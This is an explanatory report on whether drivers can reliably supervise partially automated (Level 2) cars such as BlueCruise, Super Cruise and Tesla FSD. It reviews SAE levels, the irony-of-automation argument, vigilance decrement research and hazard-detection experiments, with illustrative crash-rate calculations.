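# Can drivers reliably supervise partially automated cars? The evidence on monitoring, training and selection

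## What a partially automated car asks of its driver

A partially automated car steers, accelerates and brakes on its own while a human driver supervises. Engineers call this partial automation, or Level 2. The driver has to watch the road and the system, notice when to step in, such as when the system makes a mistake, and do so in time. Researchers, regulators and car makers disagree about how well ordinary people can do this, and about whether driver-monitoring cameras, better training or selecting suitable drivers could make them reliable. Some think the role itself is at fault, and that anyone who waits long enough for a rare error will eventually miss one.

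The number of people supervising partially automated cars is growing quickly. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford customers had driven a billion miles hands-free by autumn 2026, and that the company put more than half a million vehicles with its system on the road in 2025, 80% more than the year before. Prices are falling too. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘The price is really the point’* that Ford will fit the hardware for hands-free driving to every Fathom, an electric pickup due in 2027 from $28,350. General Motors already offers a Chevrolet Bolt with hands-free driving for $35,655, while the average American buyer of a new car pays about $51,000.

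### Systems in use in late 2026

General Motors has sold Super Cruise since 2017. St. John and Householder (2026) report in *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* that it lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but not their eyes off the road, on more than 630,000 roads in the United States and Canada. Ford's BlueCruise offers the same on over 130,000 miles of North American roads. A second generation, which Ford will launch on the Fathom, should drive from on-ramp to off-ramp and handle merges and interchanges.

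Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, goes further. It works on city streets as well as highways, makes turns, changes lanes, and can handle most of a trip while the driver watches. Tesla used to require regular pressure on the steering wheel but now uses a cabin camera to check that the driver is watching, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*. The newest version, V15, began reaching early-access users in November 2026. Tesla advertises a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, but Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that the company has not given the starting figure. Without it, nobody outside Tesla can work out how often a driver still has to step in.

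Other manufacturers are now building door-to-door systems of the same kind. Levin's *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* lists Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Rivian, Toyota, Hyundai, Stellantis and Nissan, most of them with launches planned for 2027 or 2028. Ford intends to follow within a few years. Supervising drivers have many more kinds of mistake to catch in the city than in a highway lane, because the car must handle traffic lights, pedestrians and four-way stops.

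### The levels of automation

The level numbers come from J3016, a document by the engineering standards body SAE International that sorts driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (everywhere, with no driver). The relevant distinctions for supervision are who watches the road and who takes over when the system cannot handle a situation.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
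| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
| Watching the road | Driver | System | System |
| Taking over when the system cannot cope | Driver, at once, often with no warning | Driver, after a request | System |
| Example | BlueCruise, Super Cruise, FSD | Mercedes Drive Pilot (withdrawn) | Waymo robotaxis |

SAE (2022) says that drivers using Level 2 features "must constantly supervise these support features" and must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety. It counts them as driving even when their feet are off the pedals and they are not steering (SAE, 2022).

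At Level 3 the driver may look away and has to act only when the car issues a request to intervene, which SAE's *automated driving*, an early summary of the levels, defines as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. An inattentive driver gets some time to get ready before taking over, according to CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021). GM is now trying to find out how much time people need, for an "eyes-off" system it plans to sell in 2028. Its researchers have volunteers play the phone game Candy Crush in a simulator, then interrupt them and measure how many seconds they take to regain full control. A Level 4 car never relies on a driver to take over.

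A Level 2 driver cannot wait for a request to take over. The system gives some warnings, but the driver must also catch the errors it does not detect. These silent failures are the hard part of the job. To recognise one, the driver must follow the traffic closely enough to know what the car should be doing.

For the moment, the market is moving from Level 3 back to Level 2. Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* that BMW has left its Level 3 system off the facelifted 7 Series and cites weak demand. Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot, which worked only in slow highway traffic, and turned to a more capable Level 2 system. Mercedes was responsible for any crash while Drive Pilot was active, but the driver is responsible under its replacement, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). St. John and Householder found no passenger car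 with eyes-off driving in production in October 2026. BYD has a licence to test Level 3 at up to 120 km/h in China, but Matta, in *BYD gegen Mercedes*, puts a market launch at about 2028.

An SAE level describes how the car and driver divide the driving duties, so it tells a buyer little about how well the car drives. A system that only keeps its lane on one kind of highway and a system that crosses a city unaided are both Level 2 if the driver must supervise, though the industry now calls the second kind "Level 2++". *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) examined how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use the SAE scheme. It found a gap between what the scheme offers and what those groups understand and need, but concluded that a clearly better one is difficult to propose. Product names add to the confusion. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving'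 name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading. Tesla kept the old name in the United States.

Manufacturers' manuals hold the driver responsible for the car. "You are always responsible for safe vehicle operation," Tesla writes in its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*. California law also prohibits texting at the wheel while the software drives. Drivers' habits are moving away from these rules. TechSpot reports that a full-time Uber driver in San Francisco estimated he relies on Full Self-Driving about 95% of the time. Manufacturers can share legal responsibility with the driver when a car crashes. In 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its simpler system, and ordered the company to pay $243 million.

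### Four steps of supervision

To supervise a partially automated car, the driver has to look at the road, notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene, and act. Supervision fails if the driver fails at any of these four steps.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with the first version of BlueCruise responds to a car stopped in its lane on a highway. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle, meaning one that the sensors have never registered as moving, when the Mach-E is travelling above 65 mph. It did so because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped car, and sudden braking for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking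 is a separate system, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect that system to react to a stationary car at high speed and in darkness either. The owner's manual contains general warnings about cruise control but does not mention the 65 mph limit.

So the car may hold its speed without an alarm. For the driver, this is the same as a silent failure, even if it can be considered a design choice rather than a fault.

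A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres every second. If it brakes hard on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs roughly 70 metres to stop. A driver who can first make out a stopped car 150 metres ahead therefore has 80 metres, or just over two and a half seconds, before the brakes must take hold.

The driver must first be watching the road, because time spent looking at the navigation screen leaves less time to respond. The driver must also notice that the lights of a stopped car ahead are growing too fast and that their own car is not slowing. People sometimes miss this while looking straight ahead because their mind is elsewhere, a state known as cognitive disengagement. Another vehicle can also hide the stopped car until that vehicle swerves out of the lane.

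Deciding is the step that automation makes harder, because a supervisor who sees a stopped car, unlike someone driving by hand, has to consider whether the system will brake. BlueCruise normally slows for traffic, so a driver who has watched it do so hundreds of times has reason to wait another moment. On the same assumptions, a driver who brakes one second too late hits the stopped car at about 47 mph.

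The last step is to move a foot to the brake or hands to the wheel, then brake or steer without causing a second accident. In one crash the NTSB investigated, a Mach-E struck a stationary Honda at 74.7 mph, and its data showed that neither the driver nor the system braked.

Drivers can see a stopped car from some way off, but other errors begin with the automation itself. Tesla warns that its cars can suddenly swerve "even when driving conditions appear normal and straightforward", which leaves the driver nothing to see beforehand. In 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Teslas that ran red lights with FSD engaged. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that one question is whether drivers had any warning or enough time to respond. If they did not, even the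 most attentive supervisor would have failed, and no remedy aimed at the driver would have helped.

### Where each remedy works

A driver monitoring system uses gaze, head position, eyelids or steering input to infer whether the driver is paying attention, and issues a warning if not. It mainly affects whether drivers look at the road. In the 2022 Mach-E, the first warning came after the driver had looked away continuously for five seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels more than 150 metres. Monitoring affects what drivers notice only indirectly, because a camera records where their eyes point, not what they have taken in. Tesla concedes in its manual that its monitoring may miss an inattentive driver, and that the absence of a warning does not make it safe to stop paying attention.

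Training can help with noticing and deciding. A driver who knows that at speeds above 65 mph the cruise control does not respond to stationary cars has no reason to wait and see whether it will brake. But owners cannot learn this from the manual, because Ford left it out, and Tesla says its long list of difficult situations covers "only a fraction" of the possible ones. Practice at taking over could also improve the final step by making the movement quicker and steadier, but it does little for a driver who is looking at a phone.

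Selection could in principle help at every step, if tests can identify people who stay alert longer, understand the system better or react faster. Companies can choose the safety operators they pay to supervise vehicles under test, but anyone with a licence and the money can use FSD or BlueCruise, and some of the marketing attracts people who are likely to find supervision hardest. Tesla has promoted FSD with a video of a 93-year-old owner who uses it for errands and road trips. A personal injury lawyer told Osmonbekov that the slow reactions, poor vision or memory problems that make a person want such a car also make them "a poor backup for the software". Lawyers who sue over crashes have an interest in saying so, but the argument follows from how the work is divided, since FSD does most of the steering and leaves its user to spot hazards and respond quickly.

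### Two senses of "reliable"

The claim that a remedy makes supervision reliable can mean two things. It can mean that drivers supervise better with the remedy than without it, in that they look away less or miss fewer of the situations that call for intervention. It can also mean that driver and system together crash no more often than an attentive driver would alone, which evidence of better supervision does not establish.

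A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Let *f* be the number of situations per mile in which the driver must intervene, *m* the miss rate (the share of those situations in which the driver does not act in time), and *c* the chance that a miss ends in a crash. Missed interventions then cause *f* × *m* × *c* crashes per mile. Add *r*, the rate of all other crashes, and the absolute standard requires

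*f* × *m* × *c* + *r* ≤ *h*,

where *h* is the crash rate of an attentive driver alone.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the system needs help once every 1,000 miles, half of all misses end in a crash, an attentive driver crashes once every 500,000 miles, and *r* is zero, an assumption that favors the automation. A monitoring system that cuts the miss rate from 10% to 5% halves the crashes, which is an excellent result in the comparative sense, but the car still crashes once every 40,000 miles. To meet the absolute standard, the driver could miss no more than 0.4% of the situations where the system needs help, or one in 250.

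A supervised system should be compared with an attentive person driving by hand, because the manuals require an attentive driver. If that person would have been safer without the automation, adding it has made the trip more dangerous. Real drivers are often tired, drunk or on the phone, so a system that is safer than they are could save lives even if it is less safe than an attentive driver. That is a fair argument for allowing such systems on the road, but it doesn't show that they make an attentive driver safer.

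Better software lowers the reliability required of drivers. If the system needed help only once in 100,000 miles and the other figures stayed the same, drivers could miss 40% of the situations and still meet the absolute standard. This assumes that the miss rate stays the same as errors become rarer. If drivers check the road less because the car gives them less reason to, *m* rises as *f* falls, and part of the gain is lost.

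## The theory that supervisors of automation are bound to fail

Psychologists and engineers have argued since the early 1980s that people supervise machines less well as the machines improve. Their argument covers oil refineries and cockpits as well as cars, and it has four premises. Automation leaves people to watch for rare errors. People watch badly when little happens. The longer a machine works without a mistake, the more they trust it and the less they check it. When it does make a mistake, they have lost track of the situation and are out of practice, so they respond late or clumsily.

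If the theory holds for everyone under all conditions, monitoring, training and selection can reduce the number of missed errors but never make a supervisor dependable. These measures might be enough if it holds only for ordinary people without training or monitoring.

### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the argument its classic form in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. She noted that designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave them the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. The operators must check that the automation works and take over when it does not.

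Bainbridge concluded from Norman Mackworth's experiments with people watching for rare signals that when very little happens, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour. Plants therefore need an automatic alarm, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is broken, and an operator who has seen it work for months will not be looking. Plant managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same objection applies to requiring drivers to tug the steering wheel every so often.

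She considered another difficulty more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster and better than a person, and then asks a person to check those decisions. The operator cannot follow them in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. This part of the argument applies less well to driving, because most drivers know that a car should stop at a red light and can see whether it is slowing down.

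Taking over is also hard. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may be a novice again. Operators also tend to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal running. And they need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone has a second or two.

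Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Nearly everyone who supervises a partially automated car today learned to drive without automation, but that may not be true of drivers in 2040.

She did not think the situation hopeless, however. She called it "humanly impossible" to watch for rare faults without help, but she recommended alarms, regular practice at manual control (on a simulator if necessary), and automation that fails obviously rather than deteriorating unnoticed. She also mentioned a proposal to have a computer track operators' eye movements and check that they scan their instruments properly, an early version of the idea behind driver monitoring cameras. She suggested that the systems that least often need human help may need the greatest investment in training.

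### The automation conundrum

Bainbridge had remarked in passing that operators stop checking a system that has run well for a long time. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of several decades of research, generalized this into the "automation conundrum". It holds that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators lose situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on around them and what is about to happen) and become less likely to be able to take over when needed.

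The rule predicts that drivers will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, but not how quickly that share will rise. Nor does it predict the number of accidents, which also depends on how often the system errs. *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, a set of Endsley's slides, concludes that operators can keep their situation awareness despite this tendency if designers take care over the interface and how person and machine share the work.

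### The argument applied to cars

Casner, Hutchins and Norman (2016) applied the argument to driving in *The challenges of partially automated driving*. In a column with the same title, Norman (2016) summed up the paper's warning that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security, and that people are especially bad at staying vigilant over long periods when their help isn't needed. Norman had held since 1990 that automation is most dangerous when it is nearly complete.

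Drivers also have less time than pilots to deal with a problem. Airline pilots can take minutes to work out what is wrong, but at cruising altitude, five or six miles up, they usually have that long. Norman estimated that a driver needs ten seconds or more to notice and understand an anomaly, and a car at 60 mph travels about 900 feet in ten seconds. He therefore called it "very misguided" to require drivers to be ready to take over.

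The ten seconds cannot apply to every driver and every error, since people who are watching the road brake for a stopped car much faster than that. The figure fits a driver who has lost track of what is happening. The shortage of time therefore makes inattention more dangerous, but it is not a separate reason to think supervision must fail, because a remedy that kept drivers attentive would also ease the shortage.

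Norman's evidence that drivers will seldom need to help is also weaker than it looks. He cited the American death rate of about one per 100 million miles, but that measures how often human driving kills someone. Automation may need help thousands of times more often. As an aviation safety expert pointed out, the paper also wrongly attributed a 1988 Airbus crash to a struggle between crew and automation. The captain had deliberately flown too low and slow at an air show. The paper's argument does not depend on this example.

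Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, applies this theory to today's systems in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. He imagines a car that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its driver will be ready to brake at every one, or will switch the feature off. But if the car stops correctly 999 times in a row, hardly any driver will be ready when it runs the thousandth sign. Bold warnings in the manual make no difference, because drivers learn from the car's behavior.

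In Koopman's account, drivers learn to trust each ability of the car separately. Someone whose car handles traffic lights well but gets confused where exit ramps split will relax at the lights and stay alert at the ramps. This makes automation complacency more selective than general drowsiness and harder for a camera to detect, because a driver can look straight at a traffic light while assuming the car will stop.

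Paid supervisors of test vehicles face the same trend. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argued that supervisors find it harder to ensure safety as the technology matures, because human ability does not vary linearly with the failure rate. A company that relaxed its supervision rules as its cars improved would, for part of that time, be relaxing them when they needed to be stricter.

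### Why attention fails

The longer people watch for rare signals, the less likely they are to detect them. Researchers have known about this effect, called the vigilance decrement, for more than 75 years, but they still disagree about its cause, and each explanation suggests different remedies.

The oldest explanation is that watching uses up a limited mental resource, which only rest restores. On this view watching is hard work, and people do report stress and fatigue after a long watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) also cites several studies in which performance fell faster when the task was more demanding. If depletion is the cause, an attention reminder can turn a driver's eyes back to the road but cannot restore the ability to notice things. A camera would be most useful for telling when the driver needs a break. A company could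 select people with larger reserves, but it would still have to limit their hours because those reserves would eventually run out too.

The opposite explanation is that people are understimulated. The task is so monotonous that they do it mindlessly, and their attention drifts to their own thoughts. In support, researchers have found that people sometimes do worse on an easy task alone than with a second task added, and that they report more stray thoughts as time passes. If this is right, rest would do little for a bored driver. A reminder might help briefly by breaking the monotony, and letting the driver do some of the driving might help for longer. A camera that tracks gaze would miss much of the daydreaming. An employer choosing safety operators would look more for people whose minds seldom wander than for people who react quickly.

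A third family of theories treats inattention as a reallocation of effort, in which the capacity to attend stays intact but is used for something else. According to the opportunity-cost model, people continually weigh the value of going on with a task against the value of doing something else, mostly without being aware of it. A driver whose car has stopped correctly 999 times, for example, has gained nothing from checking it each time. The resource-control account holds that mind wandering is the mind's default state, and that the control that keeps attention on the task weakens over time.

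Monitoring looks most promising on this third view, since a warning or a lockout gives drivers a reason not to look away. But it changes incentives only for the behavior the equipment measures. If a camera system penalizes looking down, drivers have reason to keep their eyes up but no added reason to think about the traffic. Selection looks less promising on this view, because the same person might supervise well under one set of incentives and badly under another. A test that candidates take while they are eager for a job may therefore be a poor predictor of their attention six months later.

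Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested the depletion theory. They showed students a rapid series of characters, each for 40 milliseconds, and asked them to press a key for a zero but not for a D or a backward D. All the students got the same ten-second pauses between blocks of trials, and half also saw their accuracy for the previous block. If performance declines because a mental resource runs down, feedback might make people try harder and do better overall, but without extra rest their performance should fall as steeply as the other students'.

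Performance fell less steeply when people got feedback. Among 595 students who did the task for nine minutes, the ability to tell zeros from Ds dropped by a standardized 0.60 between the first and last blocks without feedback, and did not measurably drop with it. Part of that difference came from a jump in performance after the first round of feedback. From the second block on, both groups declined, by 0.50 without feedback and 0.27 with it. In a second experiment, in which 99 students did the task for 18 minutes, the declines were 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it.

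A third experiment, with 281 students at a more selective university, found no benefit from feedback. These students scored much higher on reasoning tests, which could plausibly explain the result. When Robison and colleagues looked back over their data, feedback had helped the weakest reasoners most and the strongest hardly at all, but they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. All three experiments were also very different from driving. One character in six was a target, whereas a driver might wait weeks for the automation to make a serious error.

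The experiments' results are discouraging for selection. Scores on the reasoning tests correlated with detection at only .25 and .19, and so accounted for roughly 4 to 6% of the differences between people in detection. The students' own ratings of their motivation predicted detection at least as well, with correlations from .24 to .43.

Evidence against depletion does not settle which of the other two explanations is right. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* points out that the understimulation theory also predicts that motivation will help, because it re-engages a bored mind. The causes may combine. Hemmerich and colleagues describe an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady in between, though later work has not always reproduced the pattern. In 2022, *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive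 control decrement* still described depletion as the predominant account. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) wrote in *Advances in vigilance research* that no single theory fully explains the decline. They pointed to new studies in which interest and motivation reduced both mind wandering and the loss of performance over time.

### Crashes per mile

A simple model shows how much depends on the rate at which drivers get worse. Let *e* be the number of situations per mile that end in a crash unless the driver acts, and *m* the miss rate. Then

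crashes per mile = *e* × *m*.

This is the earlier formula with *f* × *c* written as *e* and all other crashes left out. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real car.

| Situations that need the driver (*e*) | Miss rate (*m*) | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 miles | 1% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 miles | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 miles | 2% | 500,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 miles | 10% | 100,000 |
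| 1 in 10,000 miles | 20% | 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 miles | 100% | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a manufacturer improves its software so that dangerous situations occur once in 10,000 miles instead of once in 1,000. If drivers respond by missing 10% of them instead of 1%, the car still crashes once every 100,000 miles. If they miss 20%, it crashes twice as often as it did before the improvement. If they miss only 2%, it crashes once every 500,000 miles, the hypothetical figure for an attentive driver alone. So when *e* is 1 in 10,000, drivers can miss at most 2% of dangerous situations if the car is to crash no more often than that.

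The last row shows that the problem ends once the software is good enough. Drivers can't miss more than 100% of situations, so at that point the car is safe even with its driver asleep. Better automation can increase crashes only in some middle range, where drivers have stopped checking and the car still needs them. Finding where that range lies, or whether a given car is in it, requires measurements of both *e* and *m* in addition to the model.

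### A strong claim and a weak one

People who say that humans cannot supervise automation may be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that ordinary drivers without aids miss too many errors for car and driver together to match an attentive driver. The strong claim is that no one could do it, however carefully chosen, trained and equipped. Given the figures above, this means that nobody can get the miss rate down to 2% when dangerous situations occur once in 10,000 miles.

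The writers who developed the argument mostly defend the weak claim. Norman comes closest to the strong one, but his co-authors later wrote *What Do We Tell the Drivers* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019). That paper works toward minimum training standards for people who drive partially automated cars, which suggests that they did not think the task impossible. Koopman says there is room on the road for Level 2 systems. He wants driver monitoring to become "attention management", in which the car helps drivers stay attentive and withholds automation from those who do not.

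The weak claim is easier to believe, and experiments on automation complacency are directly relevant to it. Proving the strong claim would require ruling out every possible aid, and a simple calculation suggests how hard that is. Suppose a driver misses 10% of dangerous situations, and an alarm gives good warning of 80% of them. If the driver handles every situation that comes with a warning and still misses 10% of the rest, the overall miss rate falls to 2%, which is just low enough. But Bainbridge's question about who watches the alarm still applies. If the driver starts to rely on the alarm and misses 30% of the situations it fails to flag, the overall rate is 6%, three times the acceptable rate. Whether the alarm is enough therefore depends on how drivers behave once they have it, which can't be worked out by logic alone.

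The supervisor does not have to be perfect, either. *Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a defense of testing automated cars on public roads, grants that both the cars and the people watching them will make mistakes, and considers how much risk is tolerable. It compares the cars with teenage learners, who may legally drive with an adult beside them. The comparison is limited because a learner makes mistakes often enough to keep the adult alert, and a good automated system does not.

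### Is the task at fault?

Peter Hancock, a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, objects to the premise that people are inherently bad at watching. *In search of vigilance* (Hancock, 2013) argues that the vigilance decrement is a sensible adjustment to poor conditions that someone else has imposed. Hancock calls it iatrogenic, the medical word for an illness caused by treatment. Observers in an experiment do not choose to stare at a display for an hour, so he holds the designer of the task responsible if their attention falls.

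Hemmerich and colleagues reply that the decline is not just a product of the laboratory, because researchers have also found it in realistic studies of automated driving and in military surveillance. But their review includes a study that supports Hancock's argument. People who examined mammograms became no worse over time at distinguishing those with signs of cancer from those without. The stakes were high, and the observers presumably cared about the outcome.

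Both sides can be right. Drivers' attention may decline on real roads because of how manufacturers have designed the task. That would count against the strong claim as a statement about human nature, since people who fail at one version of a task might manage another, but it would do less to justify keeping the present version. Hancock concludes that designers should avoid forcing people to monitor, whereas Level 2, as SAE defines it, requires constant supervision. Designers could make monitoring more engaging or require full attention only at certain moments. Following Hancock's advice fully would mean abandoning Level 2, either for a car that monitors the road itself or for one that assists a person who is still driving.

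### Does the miss rate have to rise so fast?

The other objection is that *m* need not rise as quickly as *e* falls. Driving differs from watching a blank radar screen. Hemmerich and colleagues contrast a long, empty highway, where a driver waits for rare events, with rush-hour city traffic, where there is always something to attend to. A city driver may keep watching the traffic out of habit or self-preservation long after the car has stopped making mistakes. Researchers who filmed Tesla owners in everyday use reported such "functional vigilance".

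But traffic keeps drivers busy watching other road users, while a supervisor has to catch errors by their own car. A driver can see a pedestrian step off the curb and still assume the car will brake, as they would at the thousandth stop sign. So a busy street weakens the argument that supervisors fail because they get bored more than the argument that they fail because they trust the car.

Some people may also sustain their performance well even when the group average declines. The vigilance decrement curve, in which performance falls steeply at first and then more slowly, describes groups. Hemmerich and colleagues note that it seldom fits an individual's record closely. Selection might therefore work, provided that steady performers can be identified in advance and stay steady for months.

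The miss rate can rise as a system improves, even if drivers stay just as attentive. If engineers first fix the slow, visible errors that drivers would have caught anyway, a larger share of the remaining errors will be sudden. Koopman's examples are an abrupt swerve and unexpected hard braking. Even a professional driver struggles to correct these, and he considers them design defects for which nobody should blame the supervisor.

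The strong claim, that supervisors are bound to fail, is true of errors that come too fast for a human to correct, and these errors set a minimum miss rate. In the illustrative case with a limit of 2%, a car fails the standard with any supervisor if more than one in 50 of its dangerous errors are of this kind. Bainbridge's rule for industrial processes that can fail within a few seconds and without warning was that the automation must deal with the failure itself, and that if it cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

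## Laboratory experiments on sustained attention and reliance on automation

Since the Second World War, psychologists have measured how often people miss signals they could have caught. In some experiments, volunteers only watched for a signal. In others, a machine monitored for the signal, and the volunteers had to notice when it failed.

### Mackworth's clock test

On long flights over the Bay of Biscay, British airmen watched radar screens for German submarines. They had extensive training and an obvious reason to care, but they missed more of the blips as a flight went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book about tank crews. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and Bainbridge later used his results.

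In Mackworth's test, published in 1948, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps and pressed a button whenever it jumped two steps at once. According to Gizmodo, the hand made about 12 double jumps every half hour, in sessions that usually lasted two hours. Detection fell by about 10% in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly. In later experiments of this type, performance usually levelled off after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the loss came in the first 15 minutes.

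People missed many signals even when they were fresh. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reproduces results from three early laboratories. In the laboratory with the highest detection rates, observers detected about 85% of signals at the start and 75% at the end. In the other two, they started at around 70% and finished slightly above 50%. The initial miss rates were therefore between 15% and 33%, compared with the 2% allowed for a driver in the earlier illustration.

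Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. People who rested for half an hour after their first half hour recovered fully, and feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. A telephone call encouraging people to try harder, made in the middle of a two-hour watch, also helped. *The vigilance decrement* reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so the interruption may have mattered more than the message. In 1958 another psychologist, Jenkins, found a marked benefit from 30-second interruptions every five minutes. Those interruptions were scheduled, whereas a car issues an attention reminder only after it detects inattention.

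Results also depend heavily on the signal. People detect strong signals more often than faint ones and long signals more often than short ones, though extending a signal beyond about four seconds doesn't help further. The number of things to watch has a less consistent effect. In one experiment, people monitored three displays and their performance declined from the first signal onward. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout, so a supervisor whose performance is steady may still perform poorly.

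### Failing to notice and failing to report

Someone who misses a signal may not have perceived it, or may have had a suspicion too weak to act on. Signal detection theory tells these apart by counting false alarms as well as misses. Let *H* be the share of real signals that a person reports and *F* the share of non-signals that they report by mistake. If *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, then

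*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well a person can tell signals from everything else, and the criterion (*c*) measures how much evidence they want before reporting a signal. People who become more cautious report fewer real signals and fewer false ones, so *c* rises while *d′* stays the same.

False alarms tend to become rarer during a watch, which suggests growing caution. But in two studies published in 1963, Broadbent and Gregory attributed the decline in detections to a stricter criterion, while Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. *The vigilance decrement* describes another possibility, that people stop attending for stretches of time because they look away or daydream. They report nothing during those stretches, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of more caution and less sensitivity. The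 distinction would matter a good deal in a car, because braking on weaker evidence would help a driver who has grown reluctant to intervene but not one who is daydreaming and has no evidence to weigh.

### Rare targets

People miss rare things even when they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images often miss a target if it seldom appears. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in newly trained airport security screeners and in specialists who examine medical images. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, an article by researchers in the field, puts the miss rate in breast cancer screening at 20 to 30% and suggests that rarity may explain about half of those misses.

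In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) looked for the same effect in traffic. They showed licensed drivers aged 20 to 35 dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked after each one whether it contained a hazard, such as a car braking suddenly or an animal in the road. The hazardous clips ended just before the driver who filmed them visibly reacted. Sixteen people took part in each of the first four experiments and 32 in the fifth. Everyone saw hazards at two rates, on different days.

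| Clips with a hazard | Told after each clip whether they were right | Hazards missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Yes | 18.2% |
| 4% | Yes | 39.7% |
| 50% | No | 23.6% |
| 4% | No | 26.6% |
| 10% | Yes | 36.6% |
| 1% | Yes | 56.9% |

When hazards appeared in 4% of clips instead of 50%, viewers' miss rate more than doubled and their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell hazards from ordinary traffic, did not change significantly, but their criterion rose from 0.24 to 0.99, meaning they were more reluctant to report a hazard. A habit of pressing the "no hazard" key does not explain the extra misses, because a separate group that could correct its answers still missed 34.1% of the rare hazards and 18.0% of the common ones.

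Some of this caution is reasonable. To minimize the total number of misses and false alarms, a viewer should report a hazard only if the evidence is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely to come from a hazardous clip as from a safe one, where *p* is the share of hazardous clips. This threshold is 1 when half the clips are hazardous and 24 when 4% are. Under the standard bell-curve model, the viewers' actual threshold in the 4% condition was about 12, so they reported hazards on weaker evidence than minimizing errors would require.

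On a road, though, missing a hazard is much worse than braking unnecessarily. If it counts as 100 times worse, the best threshold at 4% prevalence falls from 24 to 0.24, and the driver should brake even when the evidence leans toward no danger. The experiment didn't give viewers this incentive to avoid misses, since the screen showed "incorrect" for either kind of error. When viewers got no feedback, the effect of rarity disappeared. When the screen flagged only missed hazards, they missed 25.6% of hazards at low prevalence and 16.1% at high prevalence.

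Most of the feedback that real drivers get encourages them to wait before acting. Kosovicheva and colleagues point out that drivers who brake unnecessarily find out that they didn't need to. Drivers supervising automation likewise learn that they didn't need to intervene each time the car handles a situation by itself.

In the fifth experiment, half the viewers read a warning that people often miss rare events and an instruction to look out for them. The warning made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against telling drivers to pay attention, because the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest benefit. Each group had 16 people, and each person saw only five hazards in the 1% session, so a single miss changed their score by 20 percentage points.

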